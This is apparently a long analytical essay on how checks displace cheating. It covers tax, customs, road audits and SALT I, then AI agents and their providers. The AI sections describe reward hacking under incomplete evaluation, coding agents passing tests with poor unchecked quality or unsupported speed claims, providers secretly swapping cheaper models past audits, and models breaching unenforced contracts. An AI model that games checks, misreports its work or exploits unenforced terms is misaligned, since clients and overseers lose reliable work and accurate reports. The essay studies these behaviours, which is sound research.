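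In an invented example, c is 10 and F is 0 for splitting, while c is 6.25 and F is 2 for the zone. An importer with T = 10 gains 2.5 by splitting and 2 by using the zone, so it splits its shipments and smuggles 50 per cent of its goods. The government then doubles c for splitting. The importer's gain from splitting drops to 1.25, so it moves to the zone and smuggles 80 per cent, up from 50. A smaller importer with T = 8 finds the zone too expensive to set up, so it keeps splitting and cuts the share it smuggles from 40 per cent to 20.

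This predicts more displacement for goods with high tariffs or large import volumes, and Yang finds both. For a product group of roughly average volume, such as paper, a tariff 10 percentage points higher went with an extra 1.6 per cent of imports moving to the zones. The finding also counts against the idea that importers only wanted to avoid the delay of an inspection, since the delay is the same whatever the tariff. Some importers may have stopped breaking the law, because a manufacturer that really relocated to a zone owed no duty on its materials, but the government lost the revenue either way.

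Yang estimates that over the 15 months after the last change, the government gained $21.9 million in duties from the small shipments and lost $33.3 million through the zones. On these figures, κh was about 1.5, well above the level at which a check stops helping. The government also paid $28.0 million for inspections, at a minimum of $225 each, and saved $2.7 million in fees on goods that had avoided inspection by moving to the zones. The net loss was $36.8 million.

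Displacement explains only part of the reform's failure, because the inspections cost more than the duties they recovered. The reform would have lost about $6 million even if nobody had moved to the zones.

### Indonesian roads and the officials' relatives

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) has the strongest design of the three because Olken assigned the audits at random. In each of 608 villages in Java, a locally elected team was about to resurface a dirt road with government money, buying the materials and hiring the workers. About half the teams learned before work began that government auditors were certain to examine their project. For the rest, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

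Olken measured the missing spending independently of the auditors. He sent engineers to dig core samples from the finished roads, find out local prices and ask workers what they had earned, then compared their estimate of each road's cost with the village's accounts. In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, against 19.2 per cent in villages with one. The difference varies with the statistical method and is only 4.8 percentage points in one version, but Olken settles on about 8.

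The 8 points already allow for much of the possible displacement, because they are what remained after any shifts among the items the engineers measured. A village had to account for all the money it received, so an official who switched from inflating the bill for gravel to inflating the bill for sand would have left the engineers' total unchanged.

Cheating could still move outside the accounts. The auditors inspected the financial records and the road but did not ask about family ties. In a household survey, Olken found that the audits made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to have had a paid job on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large effects, since only about 30 per cent of all households surveyed had such a job.

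Officials who expected an audit might have hired relatives for legitimate reasons, such as trusting them or finding them easier to supervise. If trust were the reason, the audits should also have increased hiring of people with many social ties in the village, but they had no significant effect on it. Relatives were also more likely than similar people to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence for nepotism suggestive rather than conclusive.

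Nobody measured the nepotism in money, so the study gives no value for κ. It does suggest that h is small, since a relative hired for the road normally does some work for the wage, while stolen gravel contributes nothing. Olken estimates that the audits produced a net benefit of about $245 per village after paying for the auditors, mainly because better roads last longer. He counts the officials' lost takings as a cost, which makes the estimate conservative, but he doesn't include any cost for the extra jobs given to relatives.

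A rough calculation from his figures suggests that including them would not reverse the result. The extra jobs that went to relatives were about a tenth of all the jobs, and unskilled wages were about a fifth of the cost of a road. On a typical grant of $8,800, those extra jobs would have paid less than $200 in total. Even if the relatives had done no work at all, the audits would still have produced a small net gain.

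The same experiment tested a narrower check. In some villages, Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Missing wages fell from 37 to 18 per cent of reported wages, probably because workers came to claim their own pay. Missing materials went from 21 to 22 per cent, but the study is too small to distinguish that change from chance, or to tell whether any theft moved from wages to materials. If the increase was real, it offset about a quarter of the saving on wages, because a road uses more than three times as much money for materials as for unskilled labour.

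### Which checks were worth having

| Check | Cheating it reduced | What increased | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's notices about revenue | Concealed revenue, by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy where firms adjusted and knew the figure | Reported costs, by 96 cents per dollar of added revenue | About $2 million in extra tax |
| Philippine inspection of small shipments | Imports in small shipments, by 1.7 points | Imports through export zones, by 2.7 points | A loss of $36.8 million |
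| Certain audits of Indonesian roads | Missing spending, by about 8 points | Paid jobs for relatives, by 8 to 14 points | A gain of about $245 per village |

Indonesia's audits and Ecuador's notices were worthwhile despite displacement, but the Philippine reform was not. The amount of displacement is a poor guide to whether a reform is worthwhile. Ecuadorian firms made up for nearly all the revenue they could no longer conceal by cheating in other ways, but the notices still brought in money because they cost so little to send. The Philippine government needed a large return to cover its inspection fees, and its reform pushed importers towards a method that let them avoid more duty than before.

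Another advantage of the Indonesian audits was their breadth. Auditors could look at any receipt and inspect the road, so officials were left with only inferior ways to benefit, such as jobs for relatives. Ecuador's authority checked only one of the two numbers that make up profit, and the Philippine government removed only one of two large exemptions. In both countries a good substitute was available from the start, and someone who knew the business could probably have predicted it.

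None of the three studies measures what happens over many years. Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors they meet repeatedly, and Carrillo and colleagues expect firms to leave fewer records for the tax authority to find. People may also set up a new way to cheat if it lets them escape ten years of inspections, even if escaping a single inspection wouldn't justify the fixed cost.

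### SALT I, an agreement without an enforcer

A tax authority can punish a firm, but no court or police force can enforce an agreement between two nuclear powers. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, which, together with a treaty on missile defences, made up SALT I. Each country was both performer and beneficiary. If one broke the agreement, the other could complain to a joint commission, build more weapons of its own, or withdraw on six months' notice.

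The injured party would enforce the agreement itself, so it only had to see a breach, not prove it to anyone else. The difference between an observable term and a verifiable one therefore largely disappeared. The two countries relied on satellites instead of inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). The *Interim Agreement* (1972), in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, forbids each side to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately conceal things from them.

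Satellites can count missile silos, and the agreement banned building new ones for intercontinental missiles. In its letter submitting the agreement to the President, the Department of State (1972) put the American total at 1,054 and estimated the Soviet total at about 1,618, including silos under construction. The agreement also limited submarine launchers to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

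The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which is much harder to see from orbit. Engineers had learned to fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at its own target (MIRV). The agreement allowed both sides to modernise, and the Department of State listed conversion to Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, which could carry several warheads, as "not prohibited". Adding warheads therefore did not breach the agreement, though it worked against the purpose of restraining the arms race.

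Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, foresaw this in 1969, when he said that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) takes its title from his phrase. In 1972 an American official estimated that the United States had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,700. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each by 1975. If those missiles had carried one each before, the change would add 1,054 warheads, as many as building another single-warhead missile for every existing one. The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and, Kieninger reports, added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

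The additional warheads may also have been more dangerous than additional silos, which in the model means an h above 1. A new silo holding a single-warhead missile adds one warhead, but it also adds one target that the other side would have to destroy in a first strike. Two more warheads on an existing missile add no targets. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, argued in his Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control* that a rough balance in missiles had made a surprise attack less likely and that multiple warheads would restore the attacker's advantage. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, describes modernised Soviet missiles within the SALT I limits as an emerging threat to American silos.

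The freeze on silos did not necessarily cause the growth in warheads. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, four years before the agreement, because they were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm missile defences. It had also stopped adding silos before the agreement, so the freeze probably shifted little or no American effort from silos to warheads.

The Soviet side is harder to judge. Before the agreement, the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, according to a figure from Kissinger cited in Krepon (2009). The freeze did stop that growth, and the money and engineers may have gone into warheads instead. But the Soviet Union had a strong reason to copy the American MIRVs in any case, and there was no superpower without a treaty to compare it with. Kieninger goes further and argues that the agreement spurred the arms race. His evidence shows convincingly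 that the agreement failed to stop the build-up of warheads, but much less clearly that the build-up would have been smaller without it.

Verification wasn't the only reason for leaving warheads out. Officials in the State Department wanted a ban on MIRVs, but Nixon and Kissinger hoped the American lead in the technology would restore the country's superiority. In November 1974 the two governments agreed on a framework for a further treaty, which according to NTI included a limit of 1,320 MIRV systems for each side. They were now willing to count missile systems equipped for several warheads, though five years earlier Smith had failed to persuade his own government to restrict them.

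## Whether AI agents trade checked quality against unchecked quality

A worker winding clock parts in Fujian has limited time, and her attention fades towards the end of a shift. An AI agent doesn't tire, so taking care over one part of a job need not reduce its care over the others. Whether checking one part diverts effort from the rest depends on which resources the agent, or the company that runs it, can run out of.

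### What an AI agent can run out of

The obvious candidate for the limited resource is tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers usually charge for. If an operator allows 50,000 tokens for translating the supply contract, every token used to check clause numbers is unavailable for comparing clause 14 with the Portuguese. A time limit or spending cap works the same way. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models AI agents like this, with a budget that represents the computing each may use while answering. It also allows for trade-offs that a bigger budget doesn't remove, because some models may be unable to avoid hallucinations (invented facts) without getting worse in other respects.

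A token limit makes tasks compete only while more tokens still improve the work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) fitted curves of accuracy against tokens for several small models. Their curve for Llama-3.2-3B on competition mathematics implies that cutting the limit from 800 to 600 tokens per question lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while cutting it from 1,500 to 1,300 lowers accuracy by less than one point. γ is therefore close to zero when the limit is generous.

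Operators can also save money by handing some or all of the job to a cheaper model without telling the client, which has no close parallel in a factory. The client sees only text, and a cheaper model may match the original on format and punctuality but do worse on meaning.

### Choices during a job and habits from training

Checks can shape an agent's work in two ways. In the first, the agent or its operator knows what the enforcer will check in this job and divides the budget accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom model this choice.

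The second route is training. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that has learned to write code that passes tests may neglect documentation even in a job without tests. The contract model represents this neglect as a low residual motive s, not as a response to α, so relaxing the current check would not fix it.

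Some evidence suggests that the first route doesn't depend on the model's own interest in money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models did tasks that economists use to measure human effort. A verbal promise of payment had no detectable effect on their performance. A bonus clause in the prompt may therefore do little by itself. But the operator keeps the bonus, and also chooses the model and the token limit.

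### A proof that incomplete evaluation distorts effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI agents and argue that distortion is unavoidable. The four axioms behind their main result are that quality has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's resources are finite. A fifth axiom, about tools, supports a separate result.

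Let w be the true value of a dimension to the beneficiary and v the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent acts as if each dimension had an effective weight of

λv + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and

(1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the beneficiary's real objective, drives the agent. The agent has partly adopted that objective as its own, and the term (1 − λ)w represents this residual motive. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort to maximise the sum of its qualities, each multiplied by its effective weight. Quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate.

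The proof uses the ratio of effective to true weights, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index. It equals 1 − λ on every uncovered dimension and is higher on every covered one. Since total effort is fixed, the uncovered dimensions get less effort than they would from an agent that fully shared the beneficiary's objective, and the total value of the work falls. The strict version of the result requires the best plan to put some effort into every dimension, because evaluation cannot reduce effort that is already zero.

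A small case gives an idea of the size. Suppose that quality in each of two dimensions is the square root of effort, the true weights are (1, 1), the budget is 1, and the evaluation puts a weight of 1 on the first dimension only. With λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent equalises the marginal gains,

1/(2√e₁) = 0.5/(2√e₂),

so e₁ is four times e₂. Effort is 0.8 and 0.2, where the best split would be 0.5 and 0.5. The unchecked dimension has lost 60 per cent of its effort, but the total value is √0.8 + √0.2, or 1.34, against a possible 1.41. The loss is about 5 per cent.

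| λ | Effort on the checked dimension | Effort on the unchecked dimension | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Close to 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 29% |

The proposition is true in every row, so a client can't tell from the proof whether to worry. The losses also depend on how the two qualities combine, and are small here partly because the first bit of effort on each quality adds the most value. If the work were worth √(e₁e₂), so that a punctual but unfaithful translation was worth nothing, the split of 0.8 and 0.2 would lose 20 per cent.

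Wang and Huang say that developers can calculate the distortion index before deployment, because they can inspect a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) in a way that nobody can inspect a human employer's judgement. The index is useful for ranking equally valuable dimensions, but the corollary that a covered dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort is wrong. If the evaluation weight in the example falls from 1 to 0.8, the first dimension's index drops to 0.9, but its effort is 0.76, well above the ideal 0.5. Its effort is this high because its index is still well above the other dimension's, which is 0.5.

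### What the fixed budget assumes

The result assumes substitution, because under a fixed budget any effort added to the checked dimension must come from the unchecked one, whatever the job is. A limit forces this trade-off only if the agent reaches it, so Wang and Huang's defense of the assumption, that all computation is finite, is true but insufficient.

Suppose instead that the agent's total effort is unlimited and each unit lowers its payoff by about 0.35. Without the evaluation, its effective weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and it puts 0.5 units of effort into each dimension. With the evaluation, it puts 2 units into the first and still 0.5 into the second. The weights and the quality function are the same as before, but the evaluation no longer diverts effort from the second dimension.

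With the fixed budget, removing the evaluation also leaves the agent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and it then chooses the ideal split. So the model contains diversion in the strict sense, since adding the check cuts spending on unchecked quality from 0.5 to 0.2. But it gives the client no reason to add the check, because the agent always spends its whole budget and splits it ideally without one. Real clients use checks because they doubt that the agent will spend its whole budget, that it will split it well, or both.

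Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The comparison would detect choices the agent makes during a job but could miss the effects of training. A model that learned from tests to ignore documentation might ignore it equally in both conditions, which would put the estimate of λ near zero. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a covered dimension can also improve an uncovered one, which weakens the distortion. For example, more reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

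### Whether more tools make it worse

The fifth axiom says that tools create new dimensions of quality in pairs. An agent with a search tool and a payment tool can use each correctly and still pay for the wrong search result. With T tools, of which a fraction φ of all pairs interact, the number of dimensions is at least

T + φT(T − 1)/2.

If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. An evaluator that builds three checks for every tool covers 30 of the 55, but only 300 of the 5,050, or 6 per cent. If each dimension costs at least some fixed amount to check, the covered share goes to zero when spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion gets worse as agents acquire tools.

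The first half of this argument depends on assumed growth rates. An agent with a thousand tools may use five in a given job. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to T. Some checks also cover many combinations at once. For example, checking the 2,000 EUR limit in the travel contract takes one sum, however many booking tools the agent has.

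Wang and Huang say that distortion rises as coverage falls and cite their first proposition as support, but that proposition compares the agent only with the ideal, not one level of coverage with another. The square-root example shows that the claim can fail. With many equally valuable dimensions and λ fixed at 0.5, the loss depends on how the evaluation's weight changes as its coverage shrinks.

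| Share of dimensions checked | Loss if each checked dimension keeps a weight of 1 | Loss if the same total weight falls on fewer dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

In the middle column, the loss peaks at a coverage of one third and returns to zero as coverage shrinks further, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing attracts almost no effort. This column applies to a client who adds one minor check to a large job. Wang and Huang's conclusion holds in the right-hand column, which applies to a developer who trains an agent hard on the few things that programs can score.

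A single judge that scores the whole job might avoid this distortion. Wang and Huang argue that a single score covers only one dimension, but their own formula seems to allow one score to cover them all. If the score gives every dimension its true weight, then λv + (1 − λ)w equals w everywhere and nothing is distorted. The number of scores doesn't matter as long as the score falls when any quality falls, but a judge that scores this way is hard to find.

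Wang and Huang derive the prediction that the same model should do worse on dimensions nobody evaluates when it has more tools, but they do not test it experimentally.

### Code that passes its tests

Software projects have something close to such a judge. A programmer proposes a change to a shared project as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges it or sends it back. Automated tests check that the program behaves correctly, but maintainers also want readable code and documentation that fit the rest of the project, which is harder to test.

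METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests attached. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR scaled the models' results by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the model changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

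The gap looks even larger when measured in working time. METR (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an even chance of passing the tests on a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, but has the same chance of satisfying a maintainer only on a task that takes 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025 and was the newest model in the study, so the gap is probably a different size for today's models.

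These results show that unchecked quality was low, but not that the tests diverted effort from it, because the same models never did the same tasks without tests or with weaker ones. Some of the rejected changes also failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Tests are meant to catch those faults, so these cases show an imperfect check on a verifiable term. The models also had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments.

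Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a pull request validate that particular change and may reject other good solutions. This was rare in METR's small sample, occurring in one of 27 issues.

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), comes slightly closer to testing for diversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. The researchers examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They recorded the faults separately for changes that failed the tests and changes that passed.

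| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The changes that passed the tests had about as many documentation and style faults as those that failed. If the model had passed by taking effort away from documentation and style, they should have had more. This is weak evidence against a trade-off within a job. Four changes are very few, and an agent has room to do everything well on an easy task, which would hide a trade-off on hard ones. The model also couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't aim at them precisely.

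The 2026 study offers some evidence against the idea that each generation of models learned to pass tests at the expense of everything else, which should have led maintainers to find the newer models' code worse. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many test failures gave way to changes whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, so progress on tests doesn't show how good the rest of the work is. The study doesn't isolate the effect of training on tests, since developers may also have trained the newer models to write readable code.

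Records from GitHub, where many projects keep their code, are harder to interpret because a project can reject a change without anybody judging the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones from the same popular projects. It also describes a comparison in which Claude Code's pull requests did worse than human ones by the same authors in the same projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests by agents, and in the largest group nobody had meaningfully reviewed the work. In 17 per cent, the change failed an automated build or test, which is a failure on a checked term.

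Some rejections concern things that no test covers. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that pull requests rejected for poor design often didn't explain the design, so reviewers had to work out the agent's reasoning themselves. The missing explanation is the equivalent of a builder's helpful advice. This paper also makes no comparison with weaker tests.

Sometimes a term goes unchecked only because nobody bothers to check it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 pull requests in which agents claimed to make a program faster. Maintainers merged 57 per cent, mostly without giving a reason for their decision. When the researchers re-ran some of the rejected ones, most of the claimed gains did not appear. Speed is easy to measure, so maintainers could have made it a verifiable term by running a benchmark. Often there was no independent reviewer either. The person operating the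 agent had both opened and merged between 81 and 95 per cent of the merged changes by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

A direct test of diversion would resemble the Fujian experiment. The same model would attempt the same tasks under the same token limit, with visible tests that decide its score in one condition and without them in the other. Maintainers who didn't know the condition would grade the code. Repeating the experiment with double the token limit would show whether the limit caused any diversion. Testing the effects of training would require comparing copies of one model trained with different rewards.

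### Services that sell one model and run another

Most customers use a language model through an API, which takes a request and returns text. The provider states which model it runs, but the customer normally cannot check this directly. The model's identity is therefore an unverifiable term unless someone can infer it from the answers.

Audits have found many discrepancies. *AgentProv* (2026) describes an early one that compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with reference copies and flagged 11. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and examined three closely. Of the 24 combinations of service and model they tested, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers.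 On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was right 83.82 per cent of the time through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs. According to *AgentProv*, some customers who asked for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B.

Zhang and colleagues note that such evidence doesn't establish what the operators intended. A difference in the answers can also have an innocent cause. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traces one deviation to a provider whose system left out the space at the start of each answer. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports that all six third-party routes to a model differed from the official one, while the official one matched itself, but this establishes only that they behaved differently in the 12 contexts tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the Llama audit as finding that a third of services deviated from the reference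 weights, the numbers that make up the model. The audit couldn't establish that, because it compared samples of text, which can also change with settings.

Partial substitution is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that allows for the different settings honest providers use. It scores how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look out of place. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 7 per cent. The researchers then simulated a provider that sells Qwen3.8-27B but sends some requests to the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B. With 200 short answers, the audit detected the substitution 9 per cent of the time when one answer in twenty was swapped, 33 per cent when one in ten was, and 73 per cent when one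 in four was.

Longer answers raised the middle figure to 69 per cent. But when the researchers took the older model's answers from its developer's own platform, the audit of longer answers never caught a provider that swapped one answer in ten. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls detection by software alone "fundamentally unreliable" in its abstract, and a hidden downgrade to an older model in the same family is one case that supports this view.

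None of these audits shows diversion. They measure performance on a hidden term at only one strength of enforcement, and plain fraud is enough to explain a swapped model. Evidence of diversion would have to show that providers swap models more often when customers press harder on what they can see, such as price or speed. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Christian Catalini of MIT argues that firms will have an incentive to deploy agents that satisfy visible measures without proper verification, but he bases this on an economic model, not on observations of providers.

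Auditing could displace some cheating instead of removing it. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for every answer runs a high risk of being caught once customers start auditing, so it might switch to substituting one answer in ten. The audit would then still have removed nine-tenths of the cheating. A provider could also cheat on the bill. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) models providers that may either substitute a cheaper model or pad their answers with meaningless tokens.

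### Hidden choices of model and effort

Sreenivas and Larson ask what an operator would do if it could choose both the model and the number of tokens in secret and received a share α of the value of the result. The client sees how accurate the answers are but neither of the choices behind them. Accuracy for a given model is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the best the model can do, k is how quickly it gets there, and x is the number of tokens after a start-up stretch that produces no answers. The operator adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns. If a token costs c, this gives an accuracy of

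q = M(1 − τ/α), with τ = c/(Mk).

A larger share therefore leads to more tokens and better answers. Once the share is large enough to make a better model worth its price, accuracy jumps.

For one pair of models on competition mathematics, Sreenivas and Larson set the token price at 0.005 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. The operator should switch to the larger model when its share of the value passes 0.367. On their fitted curves, accuracy is about 47 per cent just below that share and 70 per cent just above it. The client does best by paying just enough to cause the switch. It then keeps 63 per cent of the larger value, or about 45, compared with about 37 under the best contract that leaves the operator with the smaller model.

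A simple learning program that knew none of this theory took the operator's role and learned to switch at a share of about 0.41. Sreenivas and Larson also gave the role to three large language models, with instructions to maximise profit and a record of the last 20 rounds. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, so AI agents can respond to payment when profit is their given objective. They also spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. Sreenivas and Larson treat this as preliminary.

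This is hidden action, the ordinary moral hazard of a single task. There is only one quality, which the client observes and pays for, so a stronger incentive cannot reduce any unchecked quality.

The example shows how attesting the model could leave the client much better off, even if the operator then uses fewer tokens. Suppose the operator's share is only 0.2. If it is free to choose the model, it picks the small one, uses about 580 tokens a question and gets 45 per cent right. If attestation forces it to use the larger model, it cuts its token use, which is still hidden, to about 460, but accuracy rises to 61 per cent. With the larger model and an operator that kept the full value of its work, accuracy would be about 78 per cent.

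The client may also want a quality it can't check, such as a clear explanation of each answer. A larger reward for accuracy may lead the operator to use the larger model, which will probably explain its answers better too. The two qualities are then cost complements, and enforcing one improves the other. But if the small model is faster, a strict deadline may lead the operator to switch to it to be safe. The explanations will then get worse, even though the agent itself never chose between speed and clarity.

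## Whether AI agents perform terms that nobody enforces

A stricter deadline can make an agent's explanations worse only if the agent would otherwise have explained itself well. In the contract model, the agent takes this unrewarded care because of the residual motive s. For AI agents, the best evidence about s comes from experiments in which the agent must give something up to help somebody and nobody rewards or punishes the choice. In experiments published in 2026, s ranged from almost zero to high enough to outweigh nearly any sacrifice tested, and it can vary by task even for a single model.

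### Paying to warn another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests models in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two agents are each responsible for a case with several options. The value of every option is visible, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks incurs a query cost k and gives up answering a question of its own, which would have earned it 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning before both agents choose.

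To isolate the decision to query, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. The team succeeds if the tested agent queries and fails if it doesn't, and the tested agent's own case turns out well either way. Success is worth 1 in total, and the tested agent receives a share α of it. (Here α is the paper's symbol for that share, not enforcement strength.) Querying gains the agent α and costs it k plus the forgone 0.35, so a purely self-interested agent queries only if its share is above

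α* = 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 loses 0.05 by querying, although the two agents together gain 0.55. An agent that valued helping at s would query once α + s exceeded 0.35 + k, so the share at which it started querying would be lower than the boundary by s. The difference between the boundary and the share at which an agent actually starts querying is therefore an estimate of s.

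Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the boundary.

| Model | Average distance of the switch from α* | Queried when it lost 0.05 | Queried at the boundary | Queried when it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

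By this measure, Sol and Nemotron have almost no residual motive. Claude Fable 5 never switched. It queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which querying reduced its net payoff, so its s was larger than nearly every loss in the experiment. Fable correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the result. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to sparing the other agent an unsafe choice.

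Opus 4.8's results are harder to interpret. It queried in 14.8 per cent of the decisions where querying reduced its payoff by 0.05, but in 46.3 per cent of all the decisions where querying reduced its payoff. It must therefore have helped more often when helping reduced its payoff by more, which no fixed value of s can explain.

The word "unsafe" may also have contributed. Developers train models to avoid harm, and warning someone about a hazard is a clear way to do that. The travel agency's agent faces no hazard when it decides whether to look at a fourth hotel, so Fable's willingness to give something up for a warning is weak evidence that it would search thoroughly.

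### The same models with a live partner

In the full game, a second agent replaces the script, and success requires both agents to query, pass on what they learn and use it. If an agent expects its partner to query, it can earn 0.50 − k from team success by querying too, or 0.35 from its own question. Querying is therefore better for it only if k is below 0.15. If its partner doesn't query, the team can't succeed, so the agent gains nothing by querying. The pair does better when both query than when neither does, as long as k is below 0.30.

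In this experiment, Fable queried in 55.6 per cent of cases when queries were free, 5.6 per cent when they cost 0.15, and never when they cost 0.40. Sol queried in 98.9 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4.4 per cent at 0.40. At a cost of 0.30, a self-interested agent would have left the querying to its partner. Fable therefore helped far more than Sol in the experiment where a script guaranteed the result, but far less in this one, where the result depended on somebody else.

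One possible explanation is that Sol looked for the best plan for the pair, while Fable expected little from its partner. Consistent with this, Sol's querying dropped off near the cost at which joint querying stops being worthwhile. Fable also had trouble carrying out the plan. At the standard cost of 0.10, it queried in 26.7 per cent of cases but passed on useful information in only 2.2 per cent, and about half its output broke the game's format rules. Its team succeeded in none of the games at any query cost, so any willingness Fable had to help produced no benefit.

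### Contracts without a court

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study a more ordinary agreement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Their test suite, ContractSim, has a caterer supply pizza, pasta and soup to a customer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd weeks, and the caterer delivers in the five even ones. After signing, they can't talk, renegotiate or get a refund. Nobody enforces the contract, so each side's only sanction is to stop performing when the other does, much as it was for the two superpowers under SALT I.

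To separate performance from negotiating skill, Sajja and colleagues gave three models 180 ready-made contracts. Each model's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract until the model broke its own. They prompted the models to maximise their profit as supplier or their private utility as customer. The table shows how often the models broke a contract with this partner.

| Model | Role | Games with an unprovoked breach | Share of classified breaches labelled deliberate |
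|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Customer | 27.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Customer | 44.4% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Supplier | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Supplier | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Supplier | 28.9% | 50.0% |

The payment schedule explains most of Sol's record as a customer. The last payment is due in week 11, after the last delivery, so a customer loses nothing by withholding it, and Sol typically withheld it. Sol met its obligations on 83 per cent of its turns, about what a customer would score by making five payments out of six. Its average result rose to 366, compared with 344 for a program that always paid a compliant supplier.

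A customer with no motive to perform unenforced terms would withhold the last payment in every contract that had one. Opus 5 looks fairly scrupulous by comparison. It played about 73 per cent of its games as a customer without an unprovoked breach, although its instructions mentioned only its own utility. It may sometimes have complied only because it didn't notice the opportunity to breach, since Sajja and colleagues classified the reasons for breaches but not the reasons for compliance.

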